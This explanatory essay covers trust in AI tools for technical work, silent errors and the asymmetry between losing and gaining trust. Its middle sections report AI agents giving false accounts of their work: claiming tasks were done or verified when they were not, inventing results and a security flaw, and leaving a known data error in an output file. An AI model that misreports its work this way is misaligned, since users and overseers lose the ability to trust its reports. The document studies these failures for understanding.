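# Trust in AI tools for high-stakes technical work, and how one failure can destroy it

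## Why technical users depend on tools they cannot fully check

Scientists and engineers now give AI tools work that used to take them hours or days, such as writing code, cleaning data and running simulations. Most of these tools are built on large language models, programs that generate text and computer code after training on very large amounts of both. An agent is a model of this kind that runs in a loop, executing commands, taking in the results and moving to the next step without a person intervening. Trusting such a tool means being willing to depend on its output without checking all of it. How much trust is justified matters most when errors are expensive and discovered late, as they may be in designing a machine or analyzing a drug trial.

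Suppose an engineer has to choose the thickness of a steel bracket that will hold a pump. Sensors on an older pump of the same type have recorded six months of vibration. She asks an AI agent to write and run a program that turns the recordings into a load history and estimates how long a 6 mm bracket would last before cracking. The program discards faulty readings, converts units, filters out noise, counts the load cycles and applies a formula for metal fatigue. Half an hour later she has a plot and an estimate of 22 years. The pump has to run for 15 years, so she orders the 6 mm steel.

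Suppose the program discarded the highest readings as sensor faults, when they were really shocks from the pump starting up, which do most of the damage. Nothing crashed, and 22 years is a believable figure. This kind of error is silent because the wrong result looks just like a right one. To catch it, she would have had to find the line of code that discards readings and know that this pump shakes hardest when it starts.

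### What stands in the way of checking

One obstacle to checking is the time it takes. She could read the program line by line or recompute a week of data by hand, but the only fully independent check is to redo the analysis another way, which is the job she gave to the tool. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that double-checking can take up the hours the tool saved. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed more than 1,100 developers worldwide. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 38% of them found AI-generated code more work to review than code written by a person.

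Some checks are easier. Anyone can test the solution of an equation by substituting it back in, and a good set of automatic tests can partly check a program. But much technical work has no such tests. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on scientists who use coding agents to modernise research software, says that many widely used tools began as code accompanying a paper, written by small academic teams with little time for testing. A scientist who has an agent rewrite such a tool can compare the new output with the old, but the old output may be wrong.

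Later steps also build on earlier ones, so a tool that is rarely wrong on any single step can still often give a wrong final answer. Suppose an analysis takes 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the final number is right only if every step is. The chance that the final number is right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%.

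Partial checking helps less than one might hope. If the engineer checks 50 of the 100 steps and corrects every error she finds, there is still only a 61% chance that everything is right. She has to check 90 steps to raise that chance to 90%.

These figures depend on their assumptions, and real errors tend to cluster. A program that confuses two units once may confuse them throughout. At the same average error rate, clustering puts more of the errors into fewer runs. In the extreme case, 99% of runs would have no errors and the rest would be wrong at every step. Some errors do no harm to the final number, and others grow until the result is absurd and the user notices. Still, an engineer who knows that each step is usually right cannot conclude that the answer is usually right without knowing how many steps there are and how the errors are distributed.

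Even with more time, the engineer may lack the knowledge to check the agent's work. She knows pumps, but she may never have compared the competing methods for counting load cycles, and the agent may have picked one she has not heard of. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term epistemic dependence for the position of people who receive guidance but often lack the knowledge to verify it. The paper's case is a client who never uses the AI directly but is advised by a human expert who has AI support. The engineer is better placed than that client for most of her problem, but she is in much the same position for the parts outside her specialty, and those may be the parts for which she wanted the tool.

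Colleagues used to fill some of these gaps. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined the statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer co-authors took part in each research task than expected from the earlier trend, and their contributions overlapped less. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had not worked together before. Bianchini and Coroama use the release date as a marker for the spread of language models, so they show that the two coincided, not that one caused the other. Their result is also not direct evidence about errors. But if two people no longer work on the same analysis, nobody besides the person who did it, or had an AI tool do it, is likely to know it well enough to see what is wrong with it.

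### How much technical work passes through AI tools

This matters because such use is common. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reported that roughly 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages. This is the company's own count, from an announcement that promotes the product, and it comes to only six or seven messages per person per week. The figure may also be out of date, since Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) had given nearly the same one, also from OpenAI, for January. The heaviest users more often request long tasks, which have the most to check. Among researchers in the top fifth of AI use in their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four hours or more, compared with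 3.5% among their peers.

In a small survey by Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, 86.1% of the 403 respondents used AI tools in their work or studies (Buntz, 2026, *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*). All were engineers or engineering students in the United States. In a larger 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question on usage worked with coding assistants or agents. Libnanews' *Developers* points out that these were volunteers whom the site recruited partly through its own pages and mailing list, so the percentage may not hold for programmers in general. The surveys do not show how much of this work is high-stakes, but some of it certainly is. @IT reports that 58% of respondents to a survey by Sonar used AI in mission-critical services.

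### Trust, reliance and calibration

Surveys like these measure use, and people can use a tool that they do not trust. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which AI researchers still build on, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the machine. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and users' confidence in their own skill also affect it.

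*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Willingness to depend on unchecked output is trust in this sense. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which is a little further from action, and would call this willingness an intention that the attitude may or may not produce. Both papers distinguish trust from the act of relying on something. An engineer may rely on a tool she distrusts because her deadline is tomorrow, or trust a tool and still check all its output because a regulator requires her to.

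Sonar's survey found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's permanent record). Many of the other 52% may check most of the time, and it can be sensible to skip a check even on code that one does not fully trust. A check that is sure to find an error is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $400 and an engineer puts the chance of an error at 2%. If an error would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000, and she should check. If it would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100, and she should skip the check even though she trusts the tool no more than before.

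If a user believes the chance of error is 0.5% when it is really 2%, she puts the expected loss from a $50,000 error at $250 instead of $1,000 and skips a check she ought to make. Lee and See call the match between trust and a machine's real capability "calibration". Trust is calibrated when it fits how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Over-trust leads people to rely on the tool where they should not, while under-trust (Lee and See say "distrust") leads them to turn down useful help.

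Users can trust automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Under-trust rarely makes the news, but an engineer who redoes all of a reliable tool's work by hand wastes effort.

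Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong for a particular task or time. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to both the function and the moment. Suppose a tool converts units correctly 99.9% of the time and chooses a suitable fatigue formula 80% of the time. A user who trusts it at 90% for everything is close to the average, but she checks the conversions too much and the formulas far too little. Keeping trust specific to the moment is even harder with AI tools that run on their makers' computers, because the maker can change the model at any time, and last month's experience may then be a poor guide.

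### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Users who cannot check most of a tool's output must base their trust on something else. Mayer and colleagues reviewed about four decades of work on trust between people and concluded that three qualities of the trusted party account for most of that trust. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and its signs include a consistent record and a match between words and actions. A perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, however strong the others are.

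The scheme does not obviously apply to software. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties that the truster sees as having a will of their own, and few people see a spreadsheet that way. Lee and See adapt the terms to machines. Ability becomes performance, which is what the machine does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, which is whether the machine's way of working suits the situation and whether the user can understand it. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is what the designers built the machine for and whether the user is using it for that.

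Ability is the easiest ground for trust to apply to an AI tool and the company behind it. The tool has ability if its analyses are correct in the field in question and on problems of the relevant difficulty. The company has ability if its staff can train, test and run the model without breaking it. The tool has integrity if it reports its work truthfully. For example, if an agent's summary states that all tests passed, the log should show that the tests ran and passed. The company has integrity if it deals honestly with customers, for instance by supplying the model they selected and announcing changes that affect the results.

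Benevolence in the strict sense hardly applies to a company that sells a service, because the company has a profit motive. The most a customer can look for is that the company's interests do not conflict with hers, and sometimes they do. For example, a provider can save money by using less computing power on each answer, and the customer may not be able to tell. For the tool itself, the nearest thing to benevolence is the aim its makers trained it for. Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that developers optimise their systems for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. If he is right, a tool can work as its designers intended and still give the pump engineer a number that is satisfying but wrong.

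Most users have direct evidence only of a tool's ability, and only from the part of its output that they check. They infer the rest from the company's reputation and its behavior when something goes wrong. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust with only one basis can be volatile, while trust with several tends to hold up better. If so, an engineer who knows only that the tool has worked so far may have less reason to keep trusting it when it fails.

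Researchers disagree about how a failure affects this kind of trust. Some hold that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called the asymmetry principle. Others hold that trust often survives failures, and that people keep depending on a tool that has already failed them. A third view is that the loss depends on what the failure reveals about the tool and its maker, and that evidence of dishonesty damages trust in a different way than evidence of incompetence.

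## How silent errors differ from visible ones

A failure can affect a user's trust only after the user knows about it. Users notice a visible error, such as a crash, a refusal or an absurd answer, immediately. If the pump engineer's program had stopped with an error message because it could not read one of the vibration files, she would have converted the file, run the program again and ordered the steel an hour later than planned.

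The program discarded the start-up shocks without showing her any message. Suppose the bracket cracks in its fourth year, after the workshop has fitted the same bracket to eleven other pumps and a colleague has copied her program to analyze the vibration of a large fan. Replacing the broken bracket would cost less than dealing with the other eleven and the fan analysis. The longer a silent error goes unnoticed, the more work comes to depend on it, including work by people who never used the tool.

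She has seen every crash the tool ever had, so she knows roughly how often it crashes. If it has run 50 jobs without crashing, the true crash rate is probably below 6%. She can learn almost nothing about silent errors from the same 50 jobs, because the results would have looked equally good whether none or ten of them were wrong. The cracked bracket may be her first evidence about silent errors, and it suggests that there are others she has not found. If only one silent error in ten is ever discovered, the simplest estimate is that the tool makes ten for each one she finds.

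After a crash she has little to recheck, because a program that stops usually leaves no result to use. But a silent error means rechecking earlier work, and how much depends on whether she can find the cause. If she finds the line of code that discarded the readings, she can look for it in her colleague's program and in her own earlier ones. With conventional software the search could end there, because a program repeats the same mistake whenever it gets the same data. But a language model writes new code for each request, so it may filter the readings sensibly in one session and badly in the next. In the worst case she has to recheck every result she accepted because it looked right.

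Whether an error is silent also depends on the user. An expert in pump vibration might have noticed the error because the plot had no start-up peaks.

### Ten lines of code and five retracted papers

Scientists had trouble with silent software errors long before they had language models. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across the membrane of a bacterium. The result mattered well beyond his field because related proteins help bacteria resist antibiotics and tumours resist drugs. By the end of 2005 his group had published four more papers on MsbA and another transporter, EmrE. All five papers wrongly showed the proteins in something close to a mirror image of their true arrangement.

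The fault lay in a program the laboratory had written itself. Crystallographers shine X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the beams it scatters. These beams come in pairs that can differ very slightly in strength, and the sign of the difference helps to show which of two mirror-image structures is the real one. Ma and Chang, in the notice that withdrew their 2004 paper on EmrE, explain that the program swapped the two members of each pair and so reversed the sign. Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, reports that Chang attributed the fault to ten lines of code. The structures were plausible enough for *Science* to publish three of the five papers.

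Some researchers had doubts from the start, because biochemical experiments on similar proteins pointed to a different arrangement. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody else had an image of the whole protein to compare with Chang's until September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related transporter. *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the *Science* papers that December, and retractions in two other journals followed.

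By then, other papers had cited the five papers 729 times. Some of the citing papers may not have depended on the structures, but Chang apologised to those who had used them and reached incorrect results. The structures had also gone into the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that other researchers use. It has since moved all five entries to its obsolete archive, according to Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*.

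If the same ten lines of code had made the program crash, the laboratory would probably have lost a day or two. Instead the error went unnoticed for five years, and its discovery discredited every structure the program had helped to produce. Chang told Gawrylewski that he had once trusted the software's output as much as a social security number, and that he now checks it "all the time". Even a small rise in the error rate a user expects can justify going from no checks to constant checks.

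### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier example of a $400 check assumed that the check would find any error. Most real checks miss some, so the rule needs another term. A check pays when

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check.

Suppose an undetected error wastes 40 hours of the engineer's work, a check takes half an hour, and the check catches 80% of errors. If there is an error, checking saves her 0.8 × 40 = 32 hours on average. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, if she puts the chance of an error above 0.5 ÷ 32, or about 1.6%.

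If the same error were visible and set her back an hour, she would notice it and lose the hour with or without a check, so checking would not save time at any error rate. Even if a check caught 80% of errors and saved the whole hour each time, it would save more time than it took only if the tool failed in more than 62.5% of tasks. Users can therefore put up with a tool that crashes fairly often.

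For the silent error, a small difference in what she believes about the tool reverses what she should do:

| Believed chance of an error | Expected cost per task without checks | Expected cost per task with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 1% | 24 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 2% | 48 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 120 minutes | 54 minutes |

The last column includes the half hour the check takes and the errors it misses. She should never check at 1% but should check every time at 2%.

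A little evidence can move a belief that far. Suppose she checked her first 100 outputs to get to know the tool and found one error. Her checks miss a fifth of errors, so her best estimate of the true rate is 1.25%, and she stops checking. A month later she checks one more output, picked at random, and finds another error. She has now found two in 101, so her estimate rises to about 2.5%, and from then on every output is worth checking.

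Whether she should keep the tool is a separate question, and it depends on how much time the tool saves her. When her estimate of the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the time she can expect to lose to errors and checks rises from 24 minutes a task to 40. If the tool saves her three hours a task, she should keep it and check its work. If it saves her only half an hour, she was right to use it before but should now stop.

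The threshold also falls as the loss grows, and the loss grows as more work comes to depend on the result. If the error would waste 400 hours instead of 40, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 0.16%, and she would have to check many hundreds of outputs to know whether the tool is that reliable. A quick look misses most silent errors, but it takes little time. If one minute spent on the plot catches a tenth of errors, then with a 40-hour loss it saves time on average when the error rate is above 0.4%.

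The rule uses averages, so it suits someone who does many similar tasks and can tolerate getting one wrong. It is a poor guide when a single error could injure a patient, because hours saved elsewhere do not make up for the injury. It also depends on an estimate of the error rate, and a user who never checks cannot tell when that rate has risen from 1% to 2% because her tasks have become harder or the maker has quietly made the tool worse.

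### Errors in the work itself

For current AI models, the chance of a silent error varies greatly with the task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville, three researchers at Microsoft, measured it on long editing jobs in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). Their test, DELEGATE-52, needs no separate answer key because it gives each model a real document, an editing task and a second instruction that undoes the first. In one case, the model had to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error.

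Each run put one document through ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The test covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as Python code, subtitles, crystallography files and recipes. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that scores how much of the content survives. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g sharply lowers a recipe's score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

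The study covered 19 models from six companies. After 20 edits, the models had lost half of the content on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter. The table shows the scores for those three and for GPT-4o, an older model. A perfect copy scores 100, and a large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
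|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Even the best models did serious damage in one or two round trips, though they copied nearly everything correctly in most. These large losses account for about 80% of the content lost. Half of the runs with Claude 4.6 Opus had no large loss, so a user who tried that model on a single document would have had an even chance of seeing nothing seriously wrong.

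A short trial is also a poor guide to long jobs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a complete document, so the errors that remain as models improve may be harder to see. No person read the documents in this test, so Laban and colleagues did not measure how many errors a user would have caught.

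Results also differed by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with practically no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. An engineer who has learned to trust a model with code has little reason to trust it as much with a parts list.

DELEGATE-52 is a harsh test in some ways. Few people ask for 20 edits without looking at the document in between, and the researchers warn that the scores depend on their set-up. Four of the models scored even lower when they could run code and use other tools, but the researchers had built only a basic system for this and say that a better one might raise the scores. Models also improve quickly. Only 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT 5.4 in the table, and developers have released stronger models since the paper came out in April 2026.

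One of these is Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected partners can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, also covers Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with added safeguards. The card describes a test similar to the pump engineer's problem. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a dataset and some existing programs to analyze it with. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the programs handled the data wrongly.

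Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, both found the problem every time, but they did not always handle it the same way. In one case, a script counted users with no recorded age as 0 years old. This affected two of 42 users and lowered the average age from 37 to about 35, which is still believable. Opus 4.8 corrected the script, told the user and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and described them as a convention of the script, though it warned that they lowered the results and offered to change the code. The warning makes the error visible to a user who reads it, but the average in the output file is still wrong, and a colleague who receives only the file has no way of knowing.

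These tests are simple and short, and Anthropic calls them "toy" tests. The company expects such failures mostly in long sessions, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would perform over a day's work on a large project. Anthropic also notes that there is no sharp line between missing an error and ignoring it.

### False reports of finished work

A user who delegates a long task may read only the agent's summary at the end. If the summary is false, it can hide an error that anyone reading the log would have seen. Anthropic tested for this by giving its models records of coding sessions with clear failures, such as failing tests or unbuilt features, and asking for a summary. Some of the requests began by praising the work. Most earlier Claude models left the failures out more than half the time. Mythos 5 omitted them much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic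 chose sessions in which the original model had misled its user, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use and are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users will get a false summary.

In a related test, Anthropic asked models to do things they couldn't do, such as running code without a tool for it. Mythos 5, the more capable model, avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had again selected hard cases, this time ones that an older model had failed. It links Mythos 5's lower score to the model's general tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline, which also helped it get more factual questions right.

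Anthropic used Claude to find and categorize clear mistakes in 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 uses (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it was not. In three, it invented details, including a security flaw it claimed to have found in a test session in which nothing had run.

In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a new software release. After a few minutes it reported no sign of errors, and an hour later it still reported no reason to reverse the release. It had searched for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names. In another case, the model rebuilt a revenue report and told the user that it had verified the result "end-to-end". It had checked the program without running it, and the program failed when the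 user ran it immediately afterward.

That user lost a few minutes to the failed report, while the faulty release kept causing errors for at least an hour. Both began with a false report, but only one user could quickly find out. The 1.8% rate for falsely reported work is just above the 1.6% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the checking rule's example, but that example assumes a loss of 40 hours, and many false reports do much less damage. However, Anthropic counted only mistakes that its automated review recognised, so the true rate of silent errors may be higher.

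Two studies of other people's work with coding agents also found many false reports by the agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. Developers objected less often over time, but false reports made up a growing share of their objections.

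The same data show how much error messages help agents correct their mistakes. Of the problems that the conversation showed had been fixed, the agent fixed only 3% unprompted. For badly formed commands, which usually produce an error message, it fixed 20% unprompted. An agent seldom gets such a message when its summary is false, so the developer usually has to object before the agent corrects it.

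Tang and colleagues could count only what developers noticed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a random sample of 435 reports with records of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 objections to false reports per 100 sessions, even though a session can contain many reports. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions and partly different sessions, but it suggests that many false claims pass without comment.

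An agent can complete a task and still make a false claim about it. One created new to-do items correctly but reported 14 open items when there were ten. Other false claims were more serious. One agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" while the old version was still running. Another passed 225 tests and announced "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. The passing tests made the false report more convincing.

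Yang and colleagues also looked at separate cases in which a user challenged a false claim and the agent admitted the error. Resolving each one took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, with a median of under six minutes. These losses are small, but they come from errors that somebody caught, and the losses when nobody objects are unknown.

Software can check a report against the records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to look for false claims in the sampled reports, and it caught 60% of them. With detailed instructions based on the kinds of false claims they had seen before, it caught 87%. The 80% catch rate in the checking example is therefore realistic for this kind of error, but it may be far too high for others. If an agent truthfully reports that it used a standard method to remove sensor readings as faulty,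 comparing the report with the log will reveal no error, even if the readings were real shocks from a pump starting up.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), researchers compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work building or improving other AI agents. In all nine reports that the records contradicted, the agent claimed that the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, although the program differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure turned out to be false. A user with limited time can therefore mostly trust an agent's admission of failure and focus on checking its claims of success. The sample is small, though. Even if one admission in ten were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about 11% of the time.

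## The view that trust is lost faster than it is gained

The asymmetry principle comes from research on why the public distrusts the managers of risky technologies. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) wrote that trust usually grows slowly, but "it can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He saw disputes over risky technologies as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that steadily destroyed trust, rather than as a product of ignorance or irrationality.

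Slovic and three colleagues gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant. Twenty-six were good news, such as good record keeping, and 19 were bad news, such as poor record keeping. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and how strongly, on a scale that went up to 7.

Slovic reported only the share of students who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the data using all the answers and found the same pattern. On average, a bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and a good one raised it by 3.07.

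The most damaging news was that the plant had falsified its records, followed by employees drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and a lie to the government. The good news that helped most was a local board with the power to close the plant. Five years without problems ranked 14th among the 26 good items, and one year without problems ranked 23rd. Most users' main evidence for trusting an AI tool is a long run of uneventful work, which did little to raise trust in this study.

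However, news of a serious accident that the staff brought under control had almost the smallest effect on trust of the 19 bad items. The averages also depend on which items the researchers chose. Falsifying records is a serious offence, whereas people expect good record-keeping, so part of the difference may come from comparing large faults with small merits.

### Slovic's reasons

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. One is that bad events are easier to notice, because most are specific incidents, such as accidents or lies, while good events are often vague. He asked how many positive events there are in a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant. The pump engineer would have the same difficulty counting positive events with a tool that gives her a correct result every day, since no single result stands out. But a silent error doesn't stand out either, so this reason applies only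 to errors that somebody finds.

People also give bad events more weight than good ones once they know about them. Psychologists have found this in many areas besides risk. Eiser and White cite a 2001 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, along with research on attention, learning, judgements of other people and decisions under uncertainty. For example, losing $100 usually upsets people more than gaining $100 pleases them. Giving bad events more weight is not always a mistake, because a failure can be more informative than a success.

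Another reason is that people tend to find the sources of bad news more credible. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants trusted a message that a food colouring was harmful more than a message that it was safe. Later work found this effect only among people who already disliked such colourings. People have good reason to be more sceptical of good news about AI tools, since much of it comes from the companies that sell them, while a user who posts a wrong result online usually has less to gain.

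Lastly, distrust keeps people away from the experiences that could correct it. An engineer who gives up on a tool will not find out that the next version is better. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026), a review of research on older adults, describes a participant with cognitive impairment whose GPS phone failed during a walk, and who then lost trust in it and stopped using a mobile phone entirely for a while. But someone who loses trust and still uses the tool, checking its work, gets better evidence than she had before.

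### Single events and general policies

The size of the asymmetry varies with the kind of news. Eiser and White divided Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident at another plant, and general policies, such as careful selection and training of employees. They then ran a second study with new items, 36 participants, and a scale that went up to 3 instead of 7.

| Kind of news | Trust gained from good news | Trust lost from bad news |
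|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's data | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's data | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, second study | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, second study | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both studies, a single bad event had about twice the effect of a single good one. For policies, the difference was small in Slovic's data and absent in the second study. A right or wrong answer from an AI tool is a single event, so one would expect a wrong answer to reduce trust much more than a right one increases it. A company's rule of announcing every change to its models is a policy, so breaking it might lose the company about as much trust as adopting it had earned.

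The asymmetry can also reverse. In another experiment, Eiser and White presented the same 12 events, six good and six bad, as news about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news did for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. Eiser and White attributed this difference to people's readiness to accept news that fits what they already believe. When they separated events from policies, though, single bad events outweighed single good ones for pharmaceuticals too.

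### Operators and forecasters who saw machines fail

Slovic's students judged the people who ran a machine, but John Lee and Neville Moray had already studied trust in machines themselves. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling the equipment by hand or leaving it to automatic controllers. Faults lowered the operators' trust in the system, and it recovered only gradually after the faults stopped. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, trust in each run depended partly on trust in the run before, so a fault went on affecting trust after the plant was working again.

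An operator of such a plant may have no better option than the automatic controller. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, of people who had to choose between a machine and a human. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and had to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

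Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the students' real results. Another made 15 predictions of its own and saw the results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. The bonus was $1 for each of ten new predictions that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

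The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human. Choosing the human cost them part of their bonus. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route forgives the mistake, but may stop trusting a satellite navigation system that makes it once.

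The participants' loss of confidence fits the asymmetry principle, since they saw good predictions as well as bad ones. But they may simply have expected too much. Someone who assumes that a statistical model is nearly perfect will lose confidence when she sees a realistic record of its predictions, even if she gives successes and failures equal weight.

A later experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite overall effect. In it, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Participants who learned the outcome after each couple moved further than those who did not.

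Ahn and colleagues also found that when participants followed the AI's advice and it turned out worse than their own first guess, their trust in the AI dropped significantly in the tasks that followed. Many then moved their predictions away from the AI's. Single failures thus lowered trust even while the AI's overall record was raising it. Differences in the choices participants faced may partly explain why Dietvorst and colleagues got a different result. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants had to accept or reject the model for ten predictions at once, whereas the speed-dating participants could take part of the AI's advice and decide again each time. An engineer who uses an AI tool is usually closer to the second situation.

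### Five confidently wrong answers

Neither of these experiments followed people for long after a failure, but an earlier one did, using a simulated AI system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

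Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was mostly higher when it was right. One group saw this behaviour for all 60 questions. A second group saw it for all but questions 11 to 15, which the AI answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 70%. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Its members also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%.

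Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows the average bets after these errors and the total that participants earned from question 19 onwards.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
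| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop after one confidently wrong answer was small enough to be due to chance, so this experiment does not support the idea that a single mistake destroys trust. The loss grew with the number of errors up to five, then levelled off. It also lasted in the group that saw five errors, where bets were no higher after question 40 than before it, although the AI had been behaving normally since question 16.

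"Lasted" here means a few minutes, since the average session took 6.7 minutes. It is also not entirely clear what the participants had lost. They were betting on their own judgement of each answer, so a low bet may mean that they no longer knew how to interpret the AI's stated confidence, not that they thought its answers were worse. That would itself be a serious loss for technical users, because stated confidence helps only those who believe it, and a few confidently wrong answers can make it useless. Right answers with low stated confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

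### Recent experiments with robots and language models

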